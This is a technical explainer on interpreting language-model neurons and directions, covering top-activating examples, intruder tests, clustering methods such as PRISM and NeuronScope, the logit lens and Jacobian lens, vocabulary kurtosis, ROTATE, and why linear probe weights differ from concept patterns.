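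Both broader selections gave more accurate descriptions on average than the top examples. Descriptions based on top examples were better at ruling out texts that didn't activate the feature, but they missed more of the texts that activated it weakly. For one feature, the top examples led to a description of buffers as things that separate or protect. Predictions of which texts activate the feature were right 74% of the time when based on this description. Examples from the whole range led to a description that also included "buff" and "Buffy", and accuracy rose to 93%.

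Another feature showed the opposite result. A description based on the top examples, about food and often leftovers, was 89% accurate, while a vague one based on the wider sample, about words near prepositions and articles, was 54% accurate, hardly better than guessing.

The three-trigger neuron shows why neither approach is always better. Out of 40 activating tokens chosen at random, about 36 would be legal text and three or four would come from HTTP requests. About 70% of such samples would contain no Korean. Taking four tokens from each decile has the same problem, because legal text makes up about 65% of even the top decile. Bricken and colleagues sampled from equal-width intervals, which give the few strongest activations as many places as the thousands in the middle. Such a sample would probably include all three triggers, but it wouldn't show how common each one is.

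Having people check a description against the whole range is expensive, because most texts provide little information about any given neuron. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, reduced the cost about 30-fold with importance sampling, which means showing raters the most informative inputs more often and correcting for that when calculating the result. They did this for image models, but the same statistics apply to text.

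### Picking out the intruder

Another remedy is to test for a pattern without asking anyone to name it. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed people five short texts. Four activated the same sparse autoencoder feature, all within one decile of activation strength, and the fifth, the intruder, did not. Someone who saw no pattern would find the intruder 20% of the time by chance.

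The researchers took the test themselves on 56 features from a small model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time overall, and 78% when the texts came from the highest deciles. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally scored lower than the researchers, but largely the same features were easy or hard for both, with a correlation of 0.84. The test should work for neurons too, but these figures are for learned features.

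A variation of the test checks whether strong and weak activations mean the same thing. All five texts activate the feature, but one comes from a different decile of activation strength. If strength made no difference to meaning, a model would pick the odd one out about 20% of the time. When four texts came from the highest decile and one from the lowest, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51% of the time. With one strong text among four weak ones, it did no better than guessing, and sometimes scored as low as 13%. One likely reason is that strong examples closely resemble each other, while weak ones vary so much that a strong one doesn't stand out.

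The intruder test can still miss rare triggers. If the four texts came from a random decile of the three-trigger neuron's activations, all four would be legal text about 70% of the time. The neuron would then get a good score, but the test would reveal little about its other two triggers, HTTP requests and Korean.

### Grouping texts before describing them

Two recent methods avoid squeezing several triggers into one description by looking for groups first. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* sets out this procedure:

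1. Run the model over a large web corpus in excerpts of up to 512 tokens, and take 1,000 excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of the neuron's average activation.
2. Use a second model to turn each excerpt into a vector that represents its meaning.
3. Sort the vectors into five clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points.
4. Show Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 strongest excerpts from each cluster and ask what they have in common.

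To score a description, the researchers had a language model write ten texts that fitted it. The score is the chance that one of these texts activates the neuron more than a random text does, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct neurons |
|---|---|---|
| One, from the top five texts | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| One, from an earlier automated method | 0.64 | 0.59 |
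| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The best of PRISM's five descriptions did much better than the single descriptions from other methods, but the average one did not. Choosing the best of five raises the score partly by luck. With only ten test texts for each description, the best of five meaningless descriptions would score about 0.61 on average. The GPT-2 XL result is far above that, while the Llama result is less impressive. These results are still good evidence that the method often finds at least one thing that activates a neuron, but they don't show that all five descriptions are correct.

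The number of clusters is also fixed at five, so a neuron that responds to only one pattern still gets five descriptions. PRISM estimates how mixed a neuron is by comparing its descriptions. For one GPT-2 XL neuron, a person rated the similarity of the descriptions at 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and PRISM calculated 0.38. PRISM uses only positive activations, so it would miss a gated neuron's negative pole. If the three triggers appeared in the sample in proportion to their frequency, only about nine of the 1,000 excerpts would be Korean, so they might not get their own cluster.

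NeuronScope, a method by Liu and colleagues, groups explanations instead of texts. GPT-4o first writes broad explanations of the texts that most activate a neuron, then splits them into single conditions, such as "activates on the symbol #". A clustering algorithm then groups similar conditions, without a preset number of groups, and the condition nearest each group's centre represents that group. GPT-4o rewrites each representative condition in up to five rounds of eight candidates and keeps the version that best predicts the neuron's activations.

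The researchers tested four layers in each of three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting raised the average correlation with the real activations in every layer, by about 0.05 to 0.10. In layer 5 of the Llama model, it rose from 0.45 to 0.51. The version without rewriting used the same groups, so the gains come from the rewriting rather than the grouping. The researchers chose the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, and these may not be typical.

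NeuronScope found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in the Llama model's layers and 2.2 to 2.5 in the other two models. Some of these meanings overlap. One Llama neuron has separate descriptions for the name "Rolla", for towns linked to notable institutions, and for towns anywhere in the world. Rolla is a university town in Missouri, so these are better understood as one theme at three levels of generality. An earlier method gave the neuron a single description, about American cities in contexts such as universities, which seems to cover most of that theme.

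### Lists that still have no theme

A researcher may separate the poles, show more context and the next token, try a second corpus, group the texts, and still see no theme. An intruder test can then show whether the texts share a pattern that is just hard to put into words. Someone who guesses on 20 tests will find four intruders on average, and eight or more only about 3% of the time. A reader who finds 12 but can't explain how has noticed a real similarity that is hard to describe.

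If readers do no better than guessing, the texts probably have no similarity that a person can see. This would be expected for a direction that mixes small amounts of many features, or for a neuron whose activations come mostly from interference. But the texts may still have the same role in the model's computation, so Tigges and colleagues base their descriptions on the circuits a neuron belongs to and treat the similarity of the texts as secondary.

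Collecting more texts that strongly activate the neuron won't determine which explanation is right, because they only show when the neuron is active. The tokens that its output vector promotes may reveal a purpose that the texts don't.

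## Why do the tokens a direction promotes look random?

A list of promoted tokens may look random because the vector has no particular effect on any word. It may also look random when the vector has a clear function. The vector may act through later layers, reduce token scores instead of raising them, or do something that no token describes. The list alone can't distinguish these cases, because vocabulary projection returns a list for any vector.

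### Vocabulary projection and the logit lens

Write W for the output matrix and w_t for its row for token t. Vocabulary projection gives the token the score

s_t = w_t · v = |w_t| × |v| × cos θ_t

where θ_t is the angle between the two vectors and the bars stand for length. The length of *v* is the same for every token, so the ranking depends only on the angle and on the length of the token's row.

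The logit lens applies the same matrix to a whole stream vector. A writer using the name nostalgebraist introduced it in a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong. It takes the stream vector h_ℓ after layer ℓ and computes

logits = W norm(h_ℓ)

where norm is the model's final rescaling step. These are the scores the model would produce if all the later layers added nothing. Researchers often use the name for both procedures, but a list for a stream vector is easier to check, because one can compare it with the token the model goes on to predict. The output vector of a single neuron makes no prediction that could serve as a check.

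The earlier lists of drinks and relative pronouns come from Geva and colleagues, who applied the projection to output vectors in 2022. In their account, each neuron's update to the stream makes a small set of related tokens more likely. This fits the neurons with tidy lists but doesn't explain what the other neurons do.

### How good the best match is by chance

If you sort 128,000 scores, some token has to come first. Suppose *v* is a random direction in the 4,096-dimensional stream of Llama-3.1-8B, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Its cosine with any one token's row is typically about 0.016, as with the feature directions earlier. The largest of V such cosines in d dimensions is roughly

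√(2 ln V / d) = √(2 × 11.76 / 4,096) ≈ 0.076

This formula gives slightly high values. A more exact calculation gives about 0.07 for the first token and 0.06 for the tenth. The same calculation gives higher values for two smaller models, because a token's row is more likely to be close to a given direction when there are fewer dimensions.

| Model | Stream entries | Vocabulary | Best cosine by chance | Tenth best by chance |
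|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 50,257 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 256,000 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 128,000 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

A cosine of 0.1 would therefore be unremarkable in GPT-2 small but well above chance in Llama-3.1-8B. Anyone who sees only the ranked tokens, without their scores, can't make this comparison.

The calculation treats the rows as independent, but they are not. Suppose "tea" ranks first by chance, and its row has a cosine of 0.7 with the row for "teas". Then "teas" has about a one in six chance of also being in the top ten, compared with about one in 13,000 for an unrelated token. So even a meaningless list can contain small groups of related words. This probably helps explain why the students in the 2022 study linked 16% of the top tokens of random vectors to a concept.

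### Long rows, rare tokens and fragments

Rows also differ in length, and a longer row produces larger scores, both positive and negative. If one token's row were twice as long as all the others, that token would be in the top ten for about 3% of random directions, nearly 400 times as often as an ordinary token. The same few odd tokens can therefore appear on the lists of many unrelated neurons. Ranking by cosine similarity instead of score removes this effect, but the model itself uses the scores.

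Some of the odd tokens are ones the model has barely learned. Developers fix the vocabulary before training, and a few of its tokens hardly ever occur in the training text. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, describe such "glitch tokens" as having vectors of extreme length. Their search for directions that give a few tokens very high scores kept converging on glitch tokens until they excluded them.

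Other entries on the lists are pieces of words. A reader can learn little from a fragment such as "utions", even if the neuron does promote it. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) show examples in *Query Lens* of sparse autoencoder features whose lists consist mostly of fragments. When they took later layers into account, the same features produced lists with a recognisable theme, so the fragments did not show that the features lacked meaning.

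### Vectors that act through later layers

Vocabulary projection measures only a vector's direct effect on the output through the residual stream. It misses the indirect effect, which comes from how the vector changes what later layers add to the stream.

The earlier toy model had the output rows (1, 2, 1) for "tea", (0, 3, 0) for "the" and (−1, 1, −1) for "Monday". Suppose an early neuron adds the vector (0.5, 0, −0.5). Vocabulary projection gives all three tokens a score of zero. Suppose a later neuron has input weights (1, 0, −1) and the output vector (1, 0, 1). The early neuron's vector gives it an input of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so it adds (1, 0, 1). The total is (1.5, 0, 0.5), which scores 2 for "tea", 0 for "the" and −2 for "Monday". The early neuron promotes "tea" through the later neuron, and projecting the early neuron's vector alone doesn't show this effect.

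In this sense, early and middle layers use different coordinates from the output. They can represent "tea" along any direction that later layers can decode, and that direction need not be close to the row for "tea" in the output matrix.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, applied the logit lens to layers 15 to 30 of Gemma-3-4B, a model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lower layers in this range gave "been", "not" and "a", which could all come next but are unrelated to animals. "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The model may have identified the spider well before layer 26 in a form that the output matrix can't decode.

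### Vectors with nothing to name

A vector may also affect the output mainly by lowering the scores of certain tokens. The informative entries are then at the bottom of the ranked list, so the top can look random. Avrahamy and colleagues detect this with skewness, which measures whether the extreme scores are mostly positive or mostly negative.

Other vectors change how confident the model is without favouring any token. They can do this because the final rescaling step divides the stream by a measure of its length. Suppose the top two tokens have logits 2 apart, so the first is about 7.4 times as likely as the second. A neuron then adds a vector as long as the stream itself, at right angles both to the stream and to the rows of the two tokens. The stream is now 1.41 times as long, so the rescaling shrinks the gap from 2 to 1.41, and the first token is only about 4.1 times as likely. Such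 a vector has scores close to zero for the tokens concerned, and its sorted list is mostly noise. Avrahamy and colleagues mention earlier work that found components that regulate confidence and others that track a token's position in the text. Both kinds operate largely outside the directions of the tokens' rows.

Much of what a model has to track is also hard to express in one word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) gives three examples from the sparse autoencoder features of a Claude model. One feature responds to the loop variable in code that counts down, another to the first digit of a page range in a citation, and a third to section headers in academic papers. All three are easy to describe from the texts that activate them, but the tokens linked to them have no apparent connection to those descriptions,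 even under the study's improved version of the logit lens.

### Kurtosis as a test

A test for noise should use all the scores, not just the top ten. For a random direction, the scores roughly follow a bell curve. If a direction promotes a few related tokens, their scores fall far outside the curve, which raises the kurtosis. A bell curve had a kurtosis of 3 in the earlier discussion of the stream's axes, but Avrahamy and colleagues subtract 3, which makes it 0.

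A few tokens can raise the kurtosis substantially. Suppose 20 of the 128,000 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B have a cosine of 0.25 with the direction, and the rest have cosines expected by chance. The cosines of those 20 tokens are then about 16 standard deviations from the average, and the kurtosis rises from 0 to about 9.

Avrahamy and colleagues trace the idea to *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), which they describe as identifying a small set of neurons with high vocabulary kurtosis, concentrated in the middle and later layers. To test whether kurtosis is related to meaning, Avrahamy and colleagues took neurons that other researchers had already linked to single concepts in two models and compared their kurtosis with that of random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron was at the 90th percentile in Llama-2-7B and at the 95th in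 OLMo-7B.

This evidence is partly circular, since those neurons' lists of promoted tokens already showed a single theme. But removing the neurons made the models worse at producing knowledge about the concepts, so the lists reflected a real function. Training produces the pattern, since median kurtosis in a version of OLMo 2 was near zero before training and rose sharply early on, especially in the middle and final layers.

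A single glitch token can give a direction high kurtosis even if the direction isn't meaningful. Kurtosis would also be low for some neurons that do have a function, such as the early neuron that promotes "tea" through a later one, a neuron that adjusts confidence, or a neuron that mixes many concepts.

### Splitting a neuron into readable parts

Avrahamy and colleagues developed a method called ROTATE for neurons that mix concepts. It searches for high-kurtosis directions near a neuron's weight vector *w*, without running the model on any text:

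1. Start from *w* and turn it to a new direction *v*, choosing the turn that minimises −λ log(1 + kurtosis) + 1 − cos(w, v). The first term rewards a list dominated by a few tokens, and the rest penalises moving away from *w*. The constant λ sets the balance.
2. Record *v* as a "vocabulary channel", and find the tokens whose scores are furthest from the average.
3. Hide those tokens from the kurtosis calculation and start again from *w*, so that the next search has to find something else.
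4. Repeat until there are 50 channels.

A channel with a readable list is weak evidence by itself, because a search like this could find one near almost any vector. For example, we could tilt a random *w* toward 20 related tokens until its cosine with the original is 0.95. If each token's row has a cosine of 0.8 with the group's shared direction, each row will have a cosine of about 0.25 with the tilted vector, as in the kurtosis example. The tilt adds 0.05 to the quantity being minimised, while the higher kurtosis subtracts about 0.7 if λ is 0.3. The search would therefore accept the tilt, even though the original *w* was unrelated to those tokens.

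The channels' top tokens also rarely appear near the top of the neuron's own list. In a sample of 20 Gemma-2-2B neurons, 97% of these tokens were outside the neuron's top 200. Their median rank was about 122,000 out of 256,000, close to the middle, as it would be for tokens picked at random.

The case for ROTATE therefore depends on how the neurons behave. In one test, a language model described each channel, and another wrote some texts that fitted the description and some that didn't. A channel passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others. In a second test, a language model was given a text that strongly activated the neuron and asked to pick the matching channel's description from five. The researchers sampled 100 neurons from each layer and compared the channels with sparse autoencoder features whose directions are similar to the neuron's weights.

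| Layer | Passed on new texts: ROTATE | SAE features | Chance | Correct choice out of five: ROTATE | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% | 55% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% | 49% | 41% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% | 55% | 42% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% | 60% | 49% |

The SAE columns show results for the better of two ways of describing the features. Guessing would score 20% in the second test. ROTATE did better than the features in every layer, and its results are too far above chance for the channels to be just artifacts of the search. But in Gemma, more than half of the channels failed the first test, so many channels may be readable without describing anything that activates the neuron.

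ROTATE helps most with weaker activations. The researchers merged a neuron's channels into one description for each sign of its activation. A language model then judged whether these or descriptions based on top-activating examples better explained a given text. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, ROTATE won 63% to 69% of comparisons with the strongest earlier method based on such examples. On the top 100 texts, it roughly tied with a simpler method that combines top examples and promoted tokens.

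### Adding the indirect effects

ROTATE still compares weights directly with the vocabulary, so it misses what later layers do. Query Lens includes their response. For each later layer k, let J_k be the matrix that describes how the layer's output changes when its input changes slightly. For a vector *v* added at layer ℓ, the scores are

s = W × (I + J_L) × … × (I + J_(ℓ+1)) × v

where L is the last layer and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. (In the full method, each layer contributes one such factor for attention and one for the MLP.) Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every route that *v* can take through the later layers. Vocabulary projection keeps only the route that skips them all. In the toy example, the route through the later neuron supplies the entire score for "tea".

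Lee, Bang and colleagues tested Query Lens on sparse autoencoder features, not neurons. They increased a feature's activation while the model continued 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and recorded the 25 tokens whose ranks rose most. They counted how many of these were among the 25 tokens each method predicted. They also asked a language model to rate from 0 to 10 how well each list fitted a single theme. The methods compared included the tuned lens, which trains a separate translation from each layer to the output.

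| Features from | Correct tokens: logit lens | Tuned lens | Query Lens | Theme rating: logit lens | Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12.6% | 12.0% | 15.2% | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1% | 5.4% | 10.6% | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 8.3% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 5.1 | 7.0 |

Query Lens made the lists more coherent and somewhat more accurate, though in the two larger models the accuracy gain is small and the confidence intervals overlap. Accuracy is far above chance, which would be about 0.05% in GPT-2, but even the best score, 15.2%, means that fewer than four of the 25 predicted tokens were right. A list with a clear theme can evidently still be a poor guide to how a feature affects the output.

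The method brought a larger improvement in predicting which tokens activate a feature. A second version of it does this by mapping the feature's input weights back to the embedding table. In GPT-2 small, its lists contained 39% of the tokens that most activated the features in a sample of sentences, compared with 8% for lists made by comparing the input weights directly with the embeddings.

### The Jacobian lens

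The matrices J_k depend on the text the model is processing, so the indirect effects of a vector can differ from one prompt to the next. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, of Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues uses an average over many texts. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the change in each output of a calculation for a small change in each input. For layer ℓ, the J-lens uses

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

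where h_ℓ,t is the stream vector at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final stream vector at the same or a later position t′. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. The readout is then

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where softmax is the step that turns logits into probabilities. For a fixed vector *v*, such as a neuron's output vector, the scores are W J_ℓ v. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens again.

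Because the average includes later positions, a high score for a word means that the vector tends to make the model output that word now or later. In the example from Gemma-3-4B, "spiders" appeared in the J-lens list at layer 21 and ranked first in layers 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens showed "spider".

To test the J-lens on Claude models, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, as the spider question does. They checked whether the intermediate word appeared near the top of the list at any layer. The J-lens did better than the logit lens and the tuned lens on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens did worst. It learns to predict the model's final output, so it tends to show the answer at every layer instead of the intermediate steps.

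The order was reversed for predicting the model's actual next token. The tuned lens did best, and the J-lens did worst through most of the network. This matters for a later, failed attempt to reproduce the J-lens on GPT-2. In GPT-2 small, the J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. In GPT-2 medium, the J-lens did better at only one of 23 layers, by a negligible margin. It also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which is closer to its purpose.

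The attempt used at most 150 sequences, but that probably doesn't explain the failure, since ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat the other lenses in the Claude study. The choice of test is a more likely explanation. Both GPT-2 tests checked for tokens in the text rather than an unstated word such as "spider", and a lens can do well on such tests by favouring common tokens such as commas. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so there was less for the J-lens to correct. Query Lens, which uses Jacobians for particular inputs, improved on the logit lens for features in GPT-2 small. The failed attempt therefore doesn't rule out indirect effects in small models, but it is a good reason not to assume that the J-lens works in every model.

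### What the J-lens leaves unread

Even in the Claude models, the J-lens covers a small part of the activity in the stream. It has one direction for each vocabulary token, and typically about 25 of these are active at once in the middle layers. Together they explain at most 10% of the variation in the stream beyond what the same number of random directions would. Excluding features that simply produce the next token, at most about 15% of sparse autoencoder features had a sharply peaked J-lens list.

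The readable part of a vector can have a large effect even when it is small. When the researchers split the vectors for various concepts into a part that the J-lens can read and a remainder, the readable part made up 6% to 7% of the variance. They used each part to replace the item a model had chosen, such as a sport, with another. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials with the readable part and in 5% with the remainder.

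In roughly the first third of the layers, the J-lens lists are noise. The researchers don't know whether those layers contain nothing that the model could put into words, or whether they do contain such content but an average Jacobian is too crude to carry it across so many layers. The researchers also can't make sense of some lists in later layers.

Concepts that take several tokens are also a problem. For "photosynthesis", the lens returned at best "phot", and for "blackmail" it returned "black". The researchers built a second lens for about 12,700 common words. They had Claude write passages that lead up to each word, then averaged the model's activations at the point where the word would come next. This lens found long words about as often as short ones. However, it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and a few irrelevant words appeared in a large share of its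 lists.

A model can also use a property without its name appearing among the top J-lens tokens. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage that called for a past-tense verb. When asked what came next, the model chose the right tense, but "past" was never among the top ten tokens at any point in the passage. "Past" did appear there when the model was asked when the events in the same passage took place.

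## Why does a trained probe find a concept without its direction being readable?

A trained probe can detect a property that never appears in a list of promoted tokens. Researchers have used linear methods to find sentiment, political ideology, truthfulness, places and dates in models' activations (*AdaptiveK*, 2025). According to *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026), features from sparse autoencoders don't consistently beat simple linear methods at such tasks. Yet an accurate probe's weight vector often looks meaningless when someone reads it as they would a neuron.

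In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, for example, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) studied five models that solve mathematics problems by writing long chains of reasoning. They trained probes to predict, from the activations on one step, whether the model could still reach the right answer without that step. Their main probe, a small network with one hidden layer, was right about 80% of the time or more. They also trained a linear version with one weight vector per layer and applied vocabulary projection to those vectors, but found no meaningful list of tokens for any model or layer. At layer 19, the top tokens included "Haarlem", "Hughes" and "Cartoon". At layer 23, most were three-digit numbers such as "037" and "770", which may reflect the mathematical text but have no clear connection to a step's importance.

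Vocabulary projection is designed for vectors that a model adds to the stream. The model never adds a probe's weights to anything, so they needn't promote any particular words, which is one reason they are hard to read.

### Filters and patterns

The best direction for detecting a concept usually differs from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explained this for recordings of brain activity. Neuroimaging researchers often trained a classifier and treated its largest weights as a map of where a mental process takes place.

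Their simplest case has two measurements. One contains the signal plus some noise, such as a heartbeat, and the other contains only the noise:

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

The same could happen with two entries of a language model's activation vector. In the made-up sentences below, the signal is 1 for past tense and 0 for present tense, and the noise comes from the topic.

| Sentence | Signal | Noise | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
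|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense, about sport | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Past tense, about cooking | 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Present tense, about sport | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Present tense, about cooking | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Subtracting x₂ from x₁ gives the tense without error, so the best weights are (1, −1). The weights are equally large, but x₂ contains no information about tense. The probe uses x₂ only to remove the topic from x₁.

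Haufe and colleagues call such a weight vector a filter. They call the direction in which the signal changes the data a pattern. Here the pattern is (1, 0), because changing the tense changes x₁ by 1 and leaves x₂ as it was. To get the pattern from the filter, one multiplies the filter by the data's covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and how much they vary together. In the four sentences, x₁ has a variance of 4.25, x₂ has a variance of 4, and their covariance is also 4:

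4.25 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0.25

4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0

The result, (0.25, 0), points in the same direction as (1, 0).

An uninformative measurement can even get the larger weight. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the best weights are proportional to (1, 2), although the second measurement has a correlation of only 0.04 with the correct class. The first measurement alone has a correlation of 0.83, and the weighted sum reaches 0.92.

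### Logistic regression and the difference of means

Many linear probes use logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The resulting weights are a filter. A simpler method, difference of means, averages the activations of each class and subtracts one average from the other. In the table, the past-tense sentences average (1, 0) and the present-tense ones (0, 0), so the difference is (1, 0), which is the pattern.

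Neither direction can replace the other. If we classify the four sentences by their readings along the difference of means, with a threshold halfway between the two averages, we get two right. This is no better than guessing, because the topic affects x₁ more than the tense does. The filter gets all four right, but anyone who used it to find which entries change with tense would get the wrong answer.

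Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured how far apart filters and patterns are in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They had the models solve problems from 25 tasks step by step, copied the activation vector from one token of this reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then trained logistic probes to predict from the vector whether the answer would be correct. Given two vectors from new questions, one that led to a correct answer and one that didn't, the Llama probes scored the first higher about 84% of the time on average.

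Across 150 probes, the median cosine between filter and pattern was 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen (angles of about 73 and 77 degrees). The pattern was nearly identical to the difference of means, with a median cosine of 0.99. This is less informative than the low cosines, because Haufe and colleagues had already shown that the pattern and the difference of means coincide exactly for least-squares regression, a related method. At a cosine of 0.30, only 9% of the filter's squared length lies along the pattern, so a vocabulary projection of the filter would mostly reflect the other 91%.

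### Cancelling other features

The noise that a probe cancels can include other features. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are not at right angles. Reading along (1, 0) gives 0.6 when only the second feature is active. The weights (1, −0.75) remove this interference, because 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0, and they still give 1 for the first feature. These weights point about 37 degrees away from the first feature's direction. If thousands of features overlap slightly, the best weights for one of them contain small corrections for many others. The list of tokens that the probe's direction promotes may then reflect the corrections more than the concept.

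Probe weights can also be calculated without training. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) models activations as combinations of items and their roles, such as a digit and its position in a sequence. The probe weights come from the pseudoinverse of the matrix in this model, which generalizes the inverse to matrices that aren't square. On digit sequences and simple sentences, probes with these weights were about as accurate as trained ones. Because the weights come from an inverse, the weights for one item depend on how the network encodes everything else.

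### Why the top examples can also look wrong

Filters explain odd tokens more easily than odd texts, because a filter detects its concept well. But it does so only on text that resembles its training data. In the made-up sentences, x₁ and x₂ always contain the same noise. Another corpus might include computer code for which x₁ is 0 and x₂ is −5. The filter's reading for that code would be 5, compared with 1 for every past-tense sentence, so the top examples would be code.

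A probe can also be accurate on a test and still produce poor examples when its concept is rare. Suppose a probe is 80% accurate on a test in which half the tokens have the concept, and its scores for tokens with and without the concept follow bell curves of equal width. The probe is then used to find the 16 highest-scoring tokens in a corpus of 10 million. If one token in 1,000 has the concept, only about nine of the 16 will have it. If one in 10,000 has it, only one or two will. With a probe that is 95% accurate, nearly all 16 would have the concept at either frequency.

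### Directions that classify equally well

The training data may not be enough to determine a probe's direction. For example, 1,000 vectors from a stream with 4,096 entries span at most 1,000 dimensions. In the remaining 3,096 dimensions, the weights can change without affecting the score of any training example. Researchers usually penalise large weights, which sets the weights in those dimensions to zero. This gives a single direction, but a different penalty could give a different one.

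A probe's direction can vary even with much more data. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. The two least similar versions of a probe had a median cosine of 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen (an angle of about 34 degrees), although all five versions usually performed about equally well. For the difference of means, the corresponding median was 0.99. Changing which questions are in the training data could therefore noticeably change the list of tokens that someone uses to interpret the filter.

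### Learning the task instead of the concept

A probe may succeed by detecting something that only accompanies the concept. If all the past-tense sentences in its training data come from news reports and all the present-tense ones from recipes, the probe could classify them perfectly by distinguishing news from recipes. Its highest-scoring sentences in a larger corpus would then come from news reports, whatever their tense.

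A flexible enough probe can also learn the task itself, without relying on what the model has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with ELMo, a 2018 language model, and 45 part-of-speech tags. For their control task, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same everywhere, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. ELMo hadn't learned these tags because they were random, so the probe had to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

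| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The three probes were equally accurate on the real tags, but the largest one could have scored almost as well by memorising words. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which often indicates its part of speech.

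They assume that only the probe can explain success on random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges this assumption. Its prompt-based probe got 74% of random tags right, which made it look unselective, but other tests in the same study suggested it was selective. If activations make it easy to identify each word, they also make random tags easier to learn, so accuracy on random tags depends on the model as well as the probe.

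*Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. This is reasonable when the worry is that a probe has memorised words, but a control has to match the suspected shortcut, and random tags wouldn't reveal that a tense probe was detecting news reports. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiment, vectors from early in the reasoning worked more often than later ones, so a probe could have scored well by inferring a vector's position. To test this, the researchers shuffled the labels among vectors at the same position and retrained the probes. In Llama, the average score fell from 0.84 to 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing, so position explains little of the result. But the original probes averaged only 0.66 on other tasks, which shows that much of what each probe had learned was specific to its own task.

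### Weekdays on a circle

Some concepts don't have a single direction for a probe to find. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as irreducible if no choice of axes can split it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. A place's latitude and longitude might not be irreducible, because they could vary independently and would then count as two features.

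The researchers grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders and plotted the part of the activations that each group could rebuild. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week appeared in order around one circle and the months around another. On a perfect circle of radius 1, a day k days after Monday has a reading of cos(2πk/7) along the axis through Monday and sin(2πk/7) along the perpendicular axis.

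| Day | Axis through Monday | Axis at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

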